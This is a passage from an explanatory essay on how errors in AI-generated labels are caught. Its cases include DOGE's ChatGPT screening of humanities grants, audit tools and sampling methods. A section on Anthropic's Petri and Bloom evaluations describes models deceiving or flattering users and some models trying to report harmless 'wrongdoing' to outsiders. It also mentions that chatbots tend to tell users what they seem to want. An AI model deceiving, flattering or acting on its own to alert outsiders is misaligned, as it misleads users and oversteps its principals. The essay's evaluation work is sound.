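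Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. The words "at all" meant that almost any connection to DEI could justify a "Yes". The prompt had no option for unclear cases, and it put the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes its text in order, so unless Fox's version of ChatGPT could reason before answering, the explanation could not have led to the verdict.

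ChatGPT also saw only the short description in the agency's spreadsheet. Cavanaugh confirmed that he and Fox didn't read the grant applications either.

Judge McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes many of the results. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, for the repair of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and for an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome. It also answered "Yes" for a project to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, on the grounds that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity.

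The answers were also inconsistent. Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*, reports that ChatGPT flagged two of the 11 descriptions that concerned new heating and cooling equipment. One was for a \$349,000 grant to the High Point Museum in North Carolina. The museum had written that the equipment would protect its "varied collections" and help keep them accessible, and ChatGPT's explanation mentioned "greater access to diverse audiences". The other flagged grant, to a museum in Vermont, mentioned climate change, and ChatGPT's explanation cited "environmental sustainability", which the usual definitions of DEI don't include.

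The wording of a description may therefore have decided whether a museum's air conditioning counted as DEI. It's hard to call either answer a mistake in the ordinary sense, because nobody had said what a correct answer would be. Tai and Li's audit of labelling instructions found the same difficulty with vague categories, but their researchers could consult a codebook.

McMahon also suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the users wanted reasons to call grants DEI. This is possible because chatbots tend to give users the answers they seem to want. But ChatGPT answered "No" for nine of the eleven heating and cooling grants, so any such effect can't have been very strong. Nobody seems to have tested the idea by running the same descriptions with a neutral prompt and a definition of DEI.

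### How far the answers drove the cancellations

Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the ratings from NEH staff. In the resulting spreadsheet, every listed grant had a "Yes" in the DEI column and an entry under "DEI Rationale". For grants that staff had flagged, the entry was a note that NEH had identified DEI involvement. For the others, it was ChatGPT's explanation, copied word for word.

Press reports have confused the resulting figures. Rogelberg, for example, writes that 1,057 of the 1,163 grants analysed with ChatGPT were flagged. According to the plaintiffs' brief, the 1,057 grants on the merged list include those that NEH staff had flagged, so ChatGPT's own share must be smaller. The court documents support these counts:

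| Grants | What the number covers |
| --- | --- |
| 1,162 | descriptions that Fox sent to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | grants marked as DEI on the merged list |
| roughly 400 | other grants from the Biden years that neither ChatGPT nor staff had flagged |
| 1,477 | grants on the lists to cancel |
| about 40 | grants from the Biden years that survived |

Fox also used keyword lists. Before he first met the agency's leaders on 12 March, he had searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He says he later discarded this list. McMahon nonetheless counts keyword searches among the methods DOGE used to select grants. The searches were repeatable, unlike ChatGPT's answers, but the phrase "melting pot" in a description was still not a sensible reason to cancel a grant.

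A "Yes" marked a grant as related to DEI, and Cavanaugh testified that such grants could not go on the list of grants to keep. A "No" gave a grant little protection. After finishing the DEI list, Fox and Cavanaugh reviewed the remaining grants from the Biden years and treated them as wasteful unless they suited the new administration's priorities. About 40 of the roughly 460 grants without a DEI label survived, most of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

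A wrong "Yes" from ChatGPT probably changed the outcome for only a small share of the grants, because DOGE would have cancelled most of them anyway. But ChatGPT's answers also supplied a reason for each cancellation, and those reasons mattered a great deal in court.

It is also unclear how well the intended human check worked. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name a case in which he read an answer, disagreed with it and spared the grant. Sometimes he agreed with ChatGPT, as when it flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which a white mob killed Black Americans, because the event affected Black civil rights. Fox testified that the label was right because the film focused on "a singular race".

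The legal power to decide belonged to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, who had worked there for more than twenty years. Nobody told him that the explanations came from ChatGPT. On 1 April, he wrote to Fox that where an explanation made clear that a project had no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding", but he added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation, and Fox sent most of the notices the next day under McDonald's name.

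McDonald's email is a reason to store explanations beside verdicts. If the column had contained only "Yes", he would have had nothing to object to. ChatGPT's explanations let him see that some of them didn't support the label, even without knowing where they came from, though he lacked the power to act on this.

The grant holders' notices said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and cited the president's agenda. They didn't mention DEI, ChatGPT or the particular project, so a museum had no way to reply that its air conditioning project had nothing to do with diversity.

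### The ruling of 7 May 2026

The lawsuit brought the process to light only after a second search for documents. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision. None showed who had chosen the grants or by what criteria, or that anyone had used AI. McMahon ordered the government to search again, and it produced about 3,700 more documents, including the spreadsheets with ChatGPT's answers. ACLS (2026) has since published 39 exhibits, including the spreadsheets, the staff ratings and the keyword list.

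On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment by punishing grant holders for viewpoints the government disliked. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by classifying grants by race, religion, sex and similar traits. DOGE also had no legal authority over the agency's grants.

The government had tried to distance itself from the classifications, arguing that Fox used ChatGPT only to bring out context. McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, which made them the government's own. McMahon compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations and then blames the software.

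The accuracy of the labels did not affect the First Amendment claim. The government argued that the court would need to check whether each grant really concerned DEI. McMahon replied that DOGE had cancelled the grants because of the label, whether or not it was right. A correct "Yes" for a book about Jewish writers and the Holocaust was as unlawful a reason for cancellation as an absurd "Yes" for the Boston Pops. The stored explanations were direct evidence for the equal protection claim. They showed that hundreds of grants had received the label only because they concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait.

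The ruling therefore doesn't establish how accurate an AI tool must be before a government may use it, and a better prompt would not have saved the cancellations. It does make clear that an agency is still responsible for a classification that a model produces.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from redirecting the money on the basis of the cancellations, but did not order immediate payment. The government appealed on 6 July, and ACLS (2026) told grant holders that the government must still comply during the appeal. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), the agency has begun to restore the grants. This comes late for some projects, such as the High Point Museum's, which had already started when the museum lost its grant. The museum had recovered about 70 percent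 of the money through a clause in the agreement.

### A résumé filter at ICE

A less well documented case comes from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which hired thousands of new officers in 2025. NBC News reported in January 2026 that ICE had used an AI tool to find applicants with law enforcement experience, who could take a shorter online course instead of training at the academy. The tool reportedly picked out people whose résumés contained the word "officer", including compliance officers and applicants who merely hoped to become ICE officers. ICE noticed the mistake in the autumn and began checking résumés by hand.

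The account relies on two unnamed law enforcement officials, and it doesn't establish what kind of AI the tool used. If it is right, the error closely resembles the one in the drug-approval example. The tool recorded a word from the document in a field as a fact about the person, and a simple rule then assigned the training. The person had no reason to complain about a shortened course, as they would about a cancelled grant.

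### Financial audits

A company's auditors check whether its accounts are free of serious errors. They can't inspect every transaction by hand, so they traditionally test a sample. AI tools can now read every invoice or score every entry in the ledger, and auditors then investigate the items the tools flag.

The obvious danger is errors in the entries that the tool doesn't flag. Suppose a tool scores 200,000 ledger entries and flags 500. The auditors examine all 500 and find 60 errors. They now know that 12 percent of the flagged entries were wrong, but they don't know the error rate among the other 199,500. To estimate it, they need to check a random sample of those entries. If they check 300 and find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, by the usual rule that the upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. That would be almost 2,000 wrong entries.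 The accounts may still be sound if the errors are small, but one of those entries could be fraudulent.

Reading every document may provide no better evidence than reading a few if the auditor's tool makes the same errors as the company's model. Suppose an invoice lists a subtotal of £9,400 and a total of £11,280 including tax, and the company's model enters £9,400 in the ledger as the total. If the auditor's tool uses a similar model to check the ledger against the invoice, it may pick the same wrong figure and report a match. It could report matches for 50,000 invoices even if the ledger entry is wrong for every invoice with that layout. A bank statement showing a payment of £11,280 would be much stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading the invoice correctly.

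The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reviewed the six largest firms in June 2025. It found that they had procedures for approving automated tools before use but did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. Firms mostly tracked how much their staff used the tools. A firm can't tell from usage alone whether a tool helps auditors catch more errors or is popular because it saves time. The regulator also published guidance on how auditors should document their use of AI.

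In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) amended its standards on audit evidence in 2024 to cover analysis done with software. The amendments require auditors to evaluate the reliability of certain electronic information that a company gives them, and clarify what auditors must do about items that an analysis flags for investigation. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so most companies' first audits under them will finish in early 2027.

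In 2024, firms told the PCAOB's staff that they used generative AI mostly for administration and research, and that the employee who used a tool remained responsible for the result. The tools and their uses have changed a lot since then. Making an employee responsible doesn't measure the tool's errors. A firm could measure them by planting known errors in old accounts, or by having experienced auditors recheck a random sample of the entries that the tool had passed.

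### How a conversation becomes a safety score

AI companies also audit their own models, often using a model as the judge. For example, Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, looks for behaviour such as deceiving users, flattering them or helping with something harmful.

A researcher starts with a short instruction that describes a situation to test. One model, the auditor, then plays a user in a conversation with the model under test. The auditor can also invent the results of tools, so the model under test may seem to be reading the email of a company that doesn't exist. Another model, the judge, then reads the transcript, picks out the relevant passages and scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on each behaviour in a list. Ordinary code averages the scores for each behaviour over all conversations, and the averages go into a table that compares models.

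Anthropic's first trial ran 111 such instructions on 14 models. A model that scores 2 for deception in all 111 conversations has the same average, 2.0 to one decimal place, as a model that scores 1 in 99 conversations and 10 in the other 12. The second model deceives people outright about a tenth of the time, but a reader who sees only the table can't tell the two apart.

An accurate score can also mislead. Petri's judge records whether a model tries to report wrongdoing to outsiders. In Anthropic's trial, some models tried to do this even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. A reader needs the transcripts to tell whether a high score reflects strong principles or poor judgement.

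The reliability of the scores depends on the judge, the model that assigns them. Anthropic has published a comparison with human raters for Bloom, a related tool from December 2025 that generates many scenarios for a single behaviour and also has a model score the transcripts. Researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 candidate judges. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores best, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean that both put the transcripts in the same order), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75.

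That is fairly close agreement, but 40 transcripts is a small sample, and the true correlation for Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. A rank correlation also ignores any constant difference between the judge's scores and people's. If a judge scored every transcript two points higher than people did, the correlation would still be perfect. But Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, and that judge would also count every transcript that people had scored 5 or 6. Anthropic reports that Opus agreed with people especially well at the top and bottom of the scale, which is reassuring about clear cases but less so about those near the cut-off.

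Rare behaviour is harder to measure because, as with rare diagnoses, false positives can outnumber true ones. Suppose a model sabotages its task in 10 of 1,000 conversations, and a judge flags 9 of those along with 20 others in which it did not. A developer can remove the false positives by having people read all 29 flagged transcripts, which would take a day or two. Finding the one case the judge missed would take far longer, because people would have to check the other 971.

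Tables that compare models from several companies need a further check, because a judge's errors may differ between models, as the scorer's errors differed between prompts in Crayton's study. A judge might score one model's blunt refusals as hostile, or miss flattery written in a style like its own. The 40 transcripts in Anthropic's comparison are too few to rule this out for a table of 14 models, since there would be only about three per model. With 50 human-scored transcripts per model, or 700 in all, a researcher could estimate the judge's error for each model and correct the averages, as prediction-powered inference does for other labels.

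## Who catches the errors

Most of the audits above relied on a person to check the model's output. An organisation can also use a second model, check a random sample or wait for complaints. Each method finds some kinds of error much better than others, and researchers have tested several of them by planting errors and counting how many are found.

### People who see the model's answer first

Reviewers usually see the model's value and decide whether it is right. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees.

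In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with one extracted value, "according to the AI", but the researchers had written these values themselves to imitate common model errors. The workers caught 82 percent of the values with a wrong digit and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong cell. They caught only 31 percent of the values that broke one of the task's definitions, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company.

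The source table and the definitions were on the screen throughout. Showing the source therefore seems to help when reviewers only have to compare two numbers, but much less when they have to interpret the source. Overall, the workers judged about 67 percent of the scored values correctly. Rejecting every value would have been correct 57 percent of the time, because four of the seven were wrong.

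A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. Workers who had to type in a replacement for each value they rejected missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. People who distrusted AI missed fewer errors than people who liked it, and were more accurate overall. The study can't show how workers would do if only one value in fifty were wrong, as in a good extraction pipeline. Long runs of correct values might make them less careful.

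Incorrect AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, which is probably a higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate.

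Anchoring can also make a model look better than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers labeled 200 quotes from community conversations about COVID-19 vaccines, with five people reading each quote. A majority agreed with 40 percent of GPT-4's labels when the workers couldn't see them, and with 81 to 87 percent when they could. Telling workers the labels came from AI made little difference. Workers who saw the labels felt more confident but didn't save any time.

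The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the workers' labels. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The assisted labels also led to different conclusions about the community. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination in the independent labels, with 4 quotes, but had 19 in the assisted ones.

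These labels are partly a matter of opinion, and some of GPT-4's suggestions may have improved on what the workers would have chosen alone. But a reference sample made this way can't be used to measure the model's errors, because the reviewers have already adopted many of them. A correction such as prediction-powered inference would then remove only the errors the reviewers didn't adopt.

### When human review works

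Human checking can be very effective. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Many speech-recognition errors produce words that make no sense in context, which probably makes them easier to notice than fluent but false sentences.

In a test of *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, people extracting data from eye patients' charts were 82.3 percent accurate by hand and 97.1 percent accurate with the AI tool. On the hardest tasks, such as finding complications after surgery, the tool alone was 92.6 percent accurate, and people working with it were 95.6 percent accurate. The people therefore cut the tool's error rate on those tasks by about 40 percent.

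There is also some evidence that doctors don't simply copy a model's assessment in everyday work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's report on a patient before the consultation. A classifier could hardly distinguish their notes from those of specialists who had received no report. But the reports contained no planted errors, so the trial doesn't show how many errors the specialists would have caught.

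One remedy for anchoring is to have people decide before they see the model's answer. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its writer, did this, and an expert then reviewed the cases where they and the model disagreed. In several of these, the model was right and the annotators had missed a clue, such as an Italian comment that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian", which suggests the writer is a vegetarian. But people then have to do all the work the model was supposed to save, so independent labelling suits a sample better than a whole database.

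An organisation can also plant errors to find out how many its reviewers miss. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors received AI-written draft replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors.

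Such a test gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors, or 30%, and find 60 real ones in the same batch. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the batch originally contained about 60 / 0.3 = 200 real errors, of which 140 remain. That assumption is often doubtful. Reviewers would catch a much larger share of the planted errors if these were wrong digits than if they were errors of definition, as the figures from Beck and colleagues show.

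People also defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. An evidence span may therefore help simply because a reviewer is more likely to read one highlighted sentence than a forty-page chart.

### Why two models can agree and both be wrong

A second model can read every record, which people usually can't. But its agreement with the first model is weak evidence that a record is correct if both make the same mistakes.

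Suppose two models fill in a yes-or-no field, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. The table compares independent errors with a case in which the second model repeats 60 percent of the first model's errors:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 81% | 86% |
| Models disagree | 18% | 8% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6% |
| Share of agreed values that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

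Sending every disagreement to a person would catch 90 percent of the first model's mistakes if the models' errors were independent, but only 40 percent if they were shared. Models with shared errors also agree more often, so someone who judged the system by its rate of agreement would prefer the worse one.

Real models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Among 349 models tested on a second set of questions with more options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

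Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so agreement above chance doesn't prove that the models have a common flaw. Whatever the cause, a model used to check another is less likely to catch the errors they share. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, a judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked the wrong answers it shared with them as correct.

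*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same problem. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

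Choosing models that differ helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. On a test of broad academic knowledge, they gave 9.0 per 100 questions instead of 9.9. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100, on Humanity's Last Exam, where they also left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority answer.

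An organisation can also require more than a simple majority when one kind of error is especially serious. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) presents a method for setting the required number of votes and calibrates it on 28 models and four tasks. The method accounts for the possibility that models share errors more often on bad cases than on good ones. A stricter threshold reduces false approvals but increases false rejections, and it doesn't stop a bad case that every model approves.

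### Second models and missing facts

Whether the second model works from scratch or checks a finished table may matter a good deal. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, the model extracted data from medical studies independently. Of its values, 92.4 percent were correct or satisfactory and 5.2 percent were false. False values were more common where the study hadn't reported the information.

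In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), by contrast, a model checked a table that people had filled in and deliberately corrupted. It caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It also approved all 40 cells that the researchers had filled with data from the wrong row or column, and cited page numbers for them. The two tests used different documents, so they don't settle which method is better, and both models are old. Still, the existing entries may anchor a model that checks a filled-in table, much as they anchor a person.

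Current models catch more errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark of scientific papers with planted errors, reports that the strongest single model found about 60 percent of the errors in astrophysics papers, and a more elaborate reviewing system found about 70 percent. Two open-weight models built for reviewing found less than 3 percent. GPT-5.5's detection rate varied from 22 to 80 percent depending on the type of error, so an overall rate is a poor predictor of how well a model will catch a particular mistake.

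*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten papers. All the systems had trouble finding omissions, and all missed the same 7 errors. The benchmark didn't count false alarms, which also matter because somebody has to read them.

Fox and colleagues tested how well model judges catch errors in clinical notes. They took accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies by adding a statement, altering one, or removing a fact. Eight versions of a model judge then scored each note against the transcript. The judges ranked the flawed copy below the accurate one 79 to 94 percent of the time when a statement had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50 percent.

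Rewording the question, asking eight times and automatically optimising the prompt didn't solve the problem. A likely explanation is that the judge can check an added statement against the transcript, but an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. The researchers therefore had a model list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. This caught 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 2.7 percent of the complete notes. A single-call version caught 36.9 percent and falsely flagged 6.2 percent.

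Even the better method missed most of the flawed notes. Both methods failed when the missing fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note, for example when the record of an examination was gone but the conclusion still referred to its result. The original judges also could not reason before answering, which may have reduced their accuracy. The doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the gap between the two may be specific to models. However, that study involved a different task, and the doctors missed most errors of both kinds.

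### Models that trust a tool's assurances

A model that audits something often receives evidence from another program. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether models check such evidence. It used pairs of C or C++ functions, one with a known security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. The model had to decide whether each function was vulnerable. It also received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it.

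Some notes gave false assurance that a vulnerable function contained a safety check it lacked. Others raised a false alarm that a repaired function lacked the check the repair had added. The model could refute either kind by reading the function. Liu and Gao compared these notes with true notes about the same operations, so only the truth of the notes changed.

A DeepSeek model recognised 75 percent of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64 percent when given false assurances. On the repaired functions, false alarms raised its accuracy from 67 to 79 percent, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of seven other models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the study's eleven model set-ups.

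The DeepSeek model disputed the notes in 80 percent of its answers when the notes contained false alarms and in 28 percent when they contained false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it separately to check each claim, it refuted 79 percent of the false alarms and 76 percent of the false assurances, so it could usually detect a false assurance but often didn't check during the audit.

Instructions to be sceptical of assurances didn't reliably improve error detection. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64 to 82 percent on the first set of functions, but only from 38 to 45 percent on new functions, which could be chance. Printing the line of code that a note cited had no effect, even though the line contradicted the note.

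Checking the notes in a separate call before the audit worked better. That call compared every note with the code, and the auditing model was then given the results, including which notes the code contradicted. On functions it hadn't seen before, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate from 54 to 66 percent when the notes gave false assurances, without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. A Qwen model gained only 6 points, which could be due to chance.

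Databases contain many assurances of this kind, such as "source checked" or "approved last year". If models treat these as they treat an analyser's notes, an auditing model that sees them may not read the chart closely. Liu and Gao tested only code, but labels can also sway models that judge ordinary text. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five models compared pairs of summaries written by the same language model. When one summary was labelled as a language model's work and the other as an older method's, the models' preferences shifted strongly towards the summary with the more favourable label.

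It seems safer to have the second model extract the value from the document without seeing the stored one, and have ordinary code compare the two. This prevents the stored value from influencing the second model, but it doesn't catch errors that both models make.

### What a random sample can show

Reviewers and second models find errors, but we can't tell from the number they find how many are left. Carefully checking a random sample can give an upper limit on how many remain. The rule of three, which gave the 1 percent limit in the ledger example, follows from a short calculation.

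If a share $p$ of the records is wrong, the chance that $n$ random records are all right is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 clean records, the limit is 1 percent.

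The rule holds only if the checker notices every error in the sample. If the checker notices only a share $s$, the limit becomes $3/(ns)$. The crowdworkers in the emissions study caught 31 percent of the errors of definition. If they found no such errors in 300 records, the true rate could still be as high as 3 / (300 × 0.31), or about 3.2 percent. Tripling the share of errors they catch would lower this limit as much as tripling the sample.

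A low overall rate can also conceal a disaster for a few people. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 records come from a small clinic with an unusual form, and the model gets every one of them wrong. The overall error rate is only 0.1 percent, and the chance that a random sample of 300 includes none of the clinic's records is

$$0.999^{300} \approx 0.74.$$

About three times in four, the sample contains no errors and the auditor correctly concludes that the error rate is below 1 percent, even though every patient at the clinic has a wrong record. The auditor would need to check about 3,000 records for a 95 percent chance of including even one of those wrong records, and might mistake that one for an isolated slip.

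### Stratified and risk-based samples

A stratified sample draws a set number of records from each group, so every group gets checked. If the database covers 200 clinics, an auditor could check five records from each, or 1,000 in all. If every record from a clinic is wrong, all five will be wrong. If only half are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error among the five is still about 97 percent.

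The auditor then has to weight each group by its size to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose the auditor instead checks 30 records from the small clinic and 270 from all the others, and finds errors in all 30 and none of the 270. The error rate in the sample is 10 percent, but the small clinic holds only 0.1 percent of the database's records, so the estimated overall rate is 0.1 percent.

Stratifying by label also helps. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends that researchers who use models as annotators measure the error for each class instead of relying on average accuracy. An insurer could check equal numbers of positive and negative diagnoses, even if positives are rare.

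Somebody has to think of the right groups to sample. A database that records the clinic probably doesn't record whether the chart mentions a diabetic parent. An auditor would have reason to search the charts for "mother" and "father" and sample from the results only if they already suspected the problem.

In risk-based sampling, a reviewer checks the most suspicious-looking records first. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) applies this to measurements extracted from scientific papers. It scores each value by how badly it violates physical laws, differs from values in other papers or departs from a statistical model's prediction based on similar materials. In a simulated database with 15 percent errors, the most suspicious tenth of the records contained 64 percent of the errors. In a database of 10,000 records, checking that tenth would find about 960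 errors, compared with 150 in a random tenth.

This works for errors that look odd. One real entry listed cadmium telluride's electro-optic coefficient, which measures how strongly a voltage changes the way a crystal bends light, as 110. The paper had reported 15.5, and the 110 came from the name of a crystal direction. But in the simulation, the combined checks caught only 55 percent of the values that belonged to another material, because many of them looked plausible.

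Manoj and colleagues also audited 112 values that their pipeline had accepted from three difficult papers, and found that 30 were wrong. Simple automatic rules, mostly about which coefficients a crystal's symmetry allows, caught 21 of these. Most of the other nine had the right number under a wrong label that the rules allowed.

An auditor still needs to check a random sample of the records that look safe, as with the unflagged ledger entries. In the simulated example, after the auditor has checked the most suspicious tenth, about 540 errors remain among the other 9,000 records, or 6 percent, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 18 errors. A true discovery might also be flagged as suspicious because it is unusual.

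### The people who use the records and the people they describe

Users are often the last to find errors because they see a value only after other software has acted on it. Sambasivan and colleagues described the general pattern in 2021, after interviewing 53 people who worked on AI in India, Africa and the United States. They used the term "data cascades" for early problems with data that compound and cause harm later. Of the interviewees, 92 percent had experienced at least one cascade. Many of the problems went unnoticed for a long time, partly because organisations valued work on models more than work on data.

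A user may notice an error because a result is implausibly good. In the simulation by Manoj and colleagues, 89 percent of the twenty highest values in the uncleaned database were errors. A lab that tried to reproduce the top-ranked materials would discover the problem quickly, but only after paying for the experiments. A lab that needed an average material would be less likely to notice the errors.

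People can sometimes spot errors in their own records that nobody else can. Fox and colleagues report an audit of three commercial products that write notes from recordings of medical consultations. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information on allergies and medication. A patient would know that no doctor had examined them over the phone, and would probably know their own allergies, but many patients never read their notes.

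People are also much more likely to report an error that hurts them. If an insurer wrongly denies someone a drug, they have a reason to appeal, although illness, cost or a confusing letter may stop them. The patient with the diabetic mother received the drug, has little reason to complain, and may not know about the false diagnosis.

Complaints therefore don't reflect how common each kind of error is. In the earlier example of 10,000 insurance requests, the model missed 100 diagnoses and invented 240. Suppose each error changed the decision, and that 30 of the people who were wrongly denied file appeals while 2 of those wrongly approved report the mistake. Wrong denials make up 94 percent of the complaints but only 29 percent of the errors. If the insurer responds by telling the model to record diagnoses more readily, it will approve even more people by mistake.

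The distortion can also be in the opposite direction if the people who give feedback have different interests. In the review of veterans' contracts, the developers corrected the prompt only for missed cuts, and the companies and hospital staff who depended on the contracts had no part in writing the prompt.

An organisation can get more useful error reports by telling people what it has recorded about them. A letter that says "we found no diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in your chart summary" gives a patient something specific to correct, unlike the humanities grant notices, which cited only the agency's priorities. The organisation should also give the recorded reason in approval letters, though most people would have little incentive to challenge an approval. Checking a random sample of approved cases is a better way to catch wrong approvals.

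The table matches common errors with the check most likely to find them:

| Error | Most likely to find it | Likely to miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong digit, or a value from the wrong cell | a person comparing the value with the source | a format check |
| Value that breaks a definition | an expert who knows the definition | a crowdworker |
| Physically impossible combination of values | code that tests the values together | a range check on each value |
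| Missing fact | a reader who lists the source's facts first | a model asked whether anything is missing |
| Misreading that several models share | a person who labels without seeing their answers | a vote among the models |
| Errors confined to a small known group | a stratified sample | a simple random sample of 300 |
| Mistake in the source document | the person it describes, or an independent record | anyone who checks only that document |
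| Wrong denial | the person denied | a review of approvals |
| Wrong approval | a random sample of approvals | a review of complaints |

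## Does deterministic code make the system auditable?

Reviewers, second models and random samples all cost money. Some developers hope to need fewer of them by limiting the model to writing code or filling in fields and leaving the decisions to fixed code.

### The case for fixed code

Trooskens and colleagues make the strongest version of this argument. In their design, the model writes functions of 20 to 50 lines that fit into templates people have already tested. The code must then pass a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run and a comparison of its outputs with known answers. They say this makes the system fully auditable because "every decision traces to a specific line of code".

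Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026), in *Metadata-Driven AI*, give the model a description of the data instead of the full data. In their main example, a user has a table of 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting wildlife and asks which five species caused the most damage. The model receives only the column names, ranges and a few sample values. It writes a short program, which the user's computer runs on the full table. The user can run the same program on next year's table without the model. Pawlak and colleagues argue that once someone has validated such a program, "any error is a programming error that can be found and fixed".

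There are good reasons to think deterministic code makes a system auditable. Someone who reads the wildlife program can see that it counts an empty cost as zero and can object, whereas nobody can read a language model's parameters that way.

### Three meanings of "auditable"

People use "auditable" for at least three different abilities:

| Ability | Question it answers | What an auditor needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
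| Replay | Do the same recorded inputs give the same output again? | the inputs and the same code or model |
| Traceability | Which input and which line of code produced the decision? | the inputs, the code and a record of the run |
| Checking against the source | Do the inputs match the document they came from? | the document, and preferably the passage |

Deterministic code lets an auditor replay and trace every step after the model's answer. But the code receives only the extracted values, so the auditor can't use it to check them against the source. In the drug-approval example, the rule received only `true`, which didn't show that the diabetes was the mother's.

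The wildlife program avoids this problem because it reads the original table directly, without a model processing the data first. But this works only when a program can do the whole task. Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't cover tasks such as summarising free text or judging the tone of a message, since a model has to read the data. Finding a diagnosis in a patient's chart is usually such a task.

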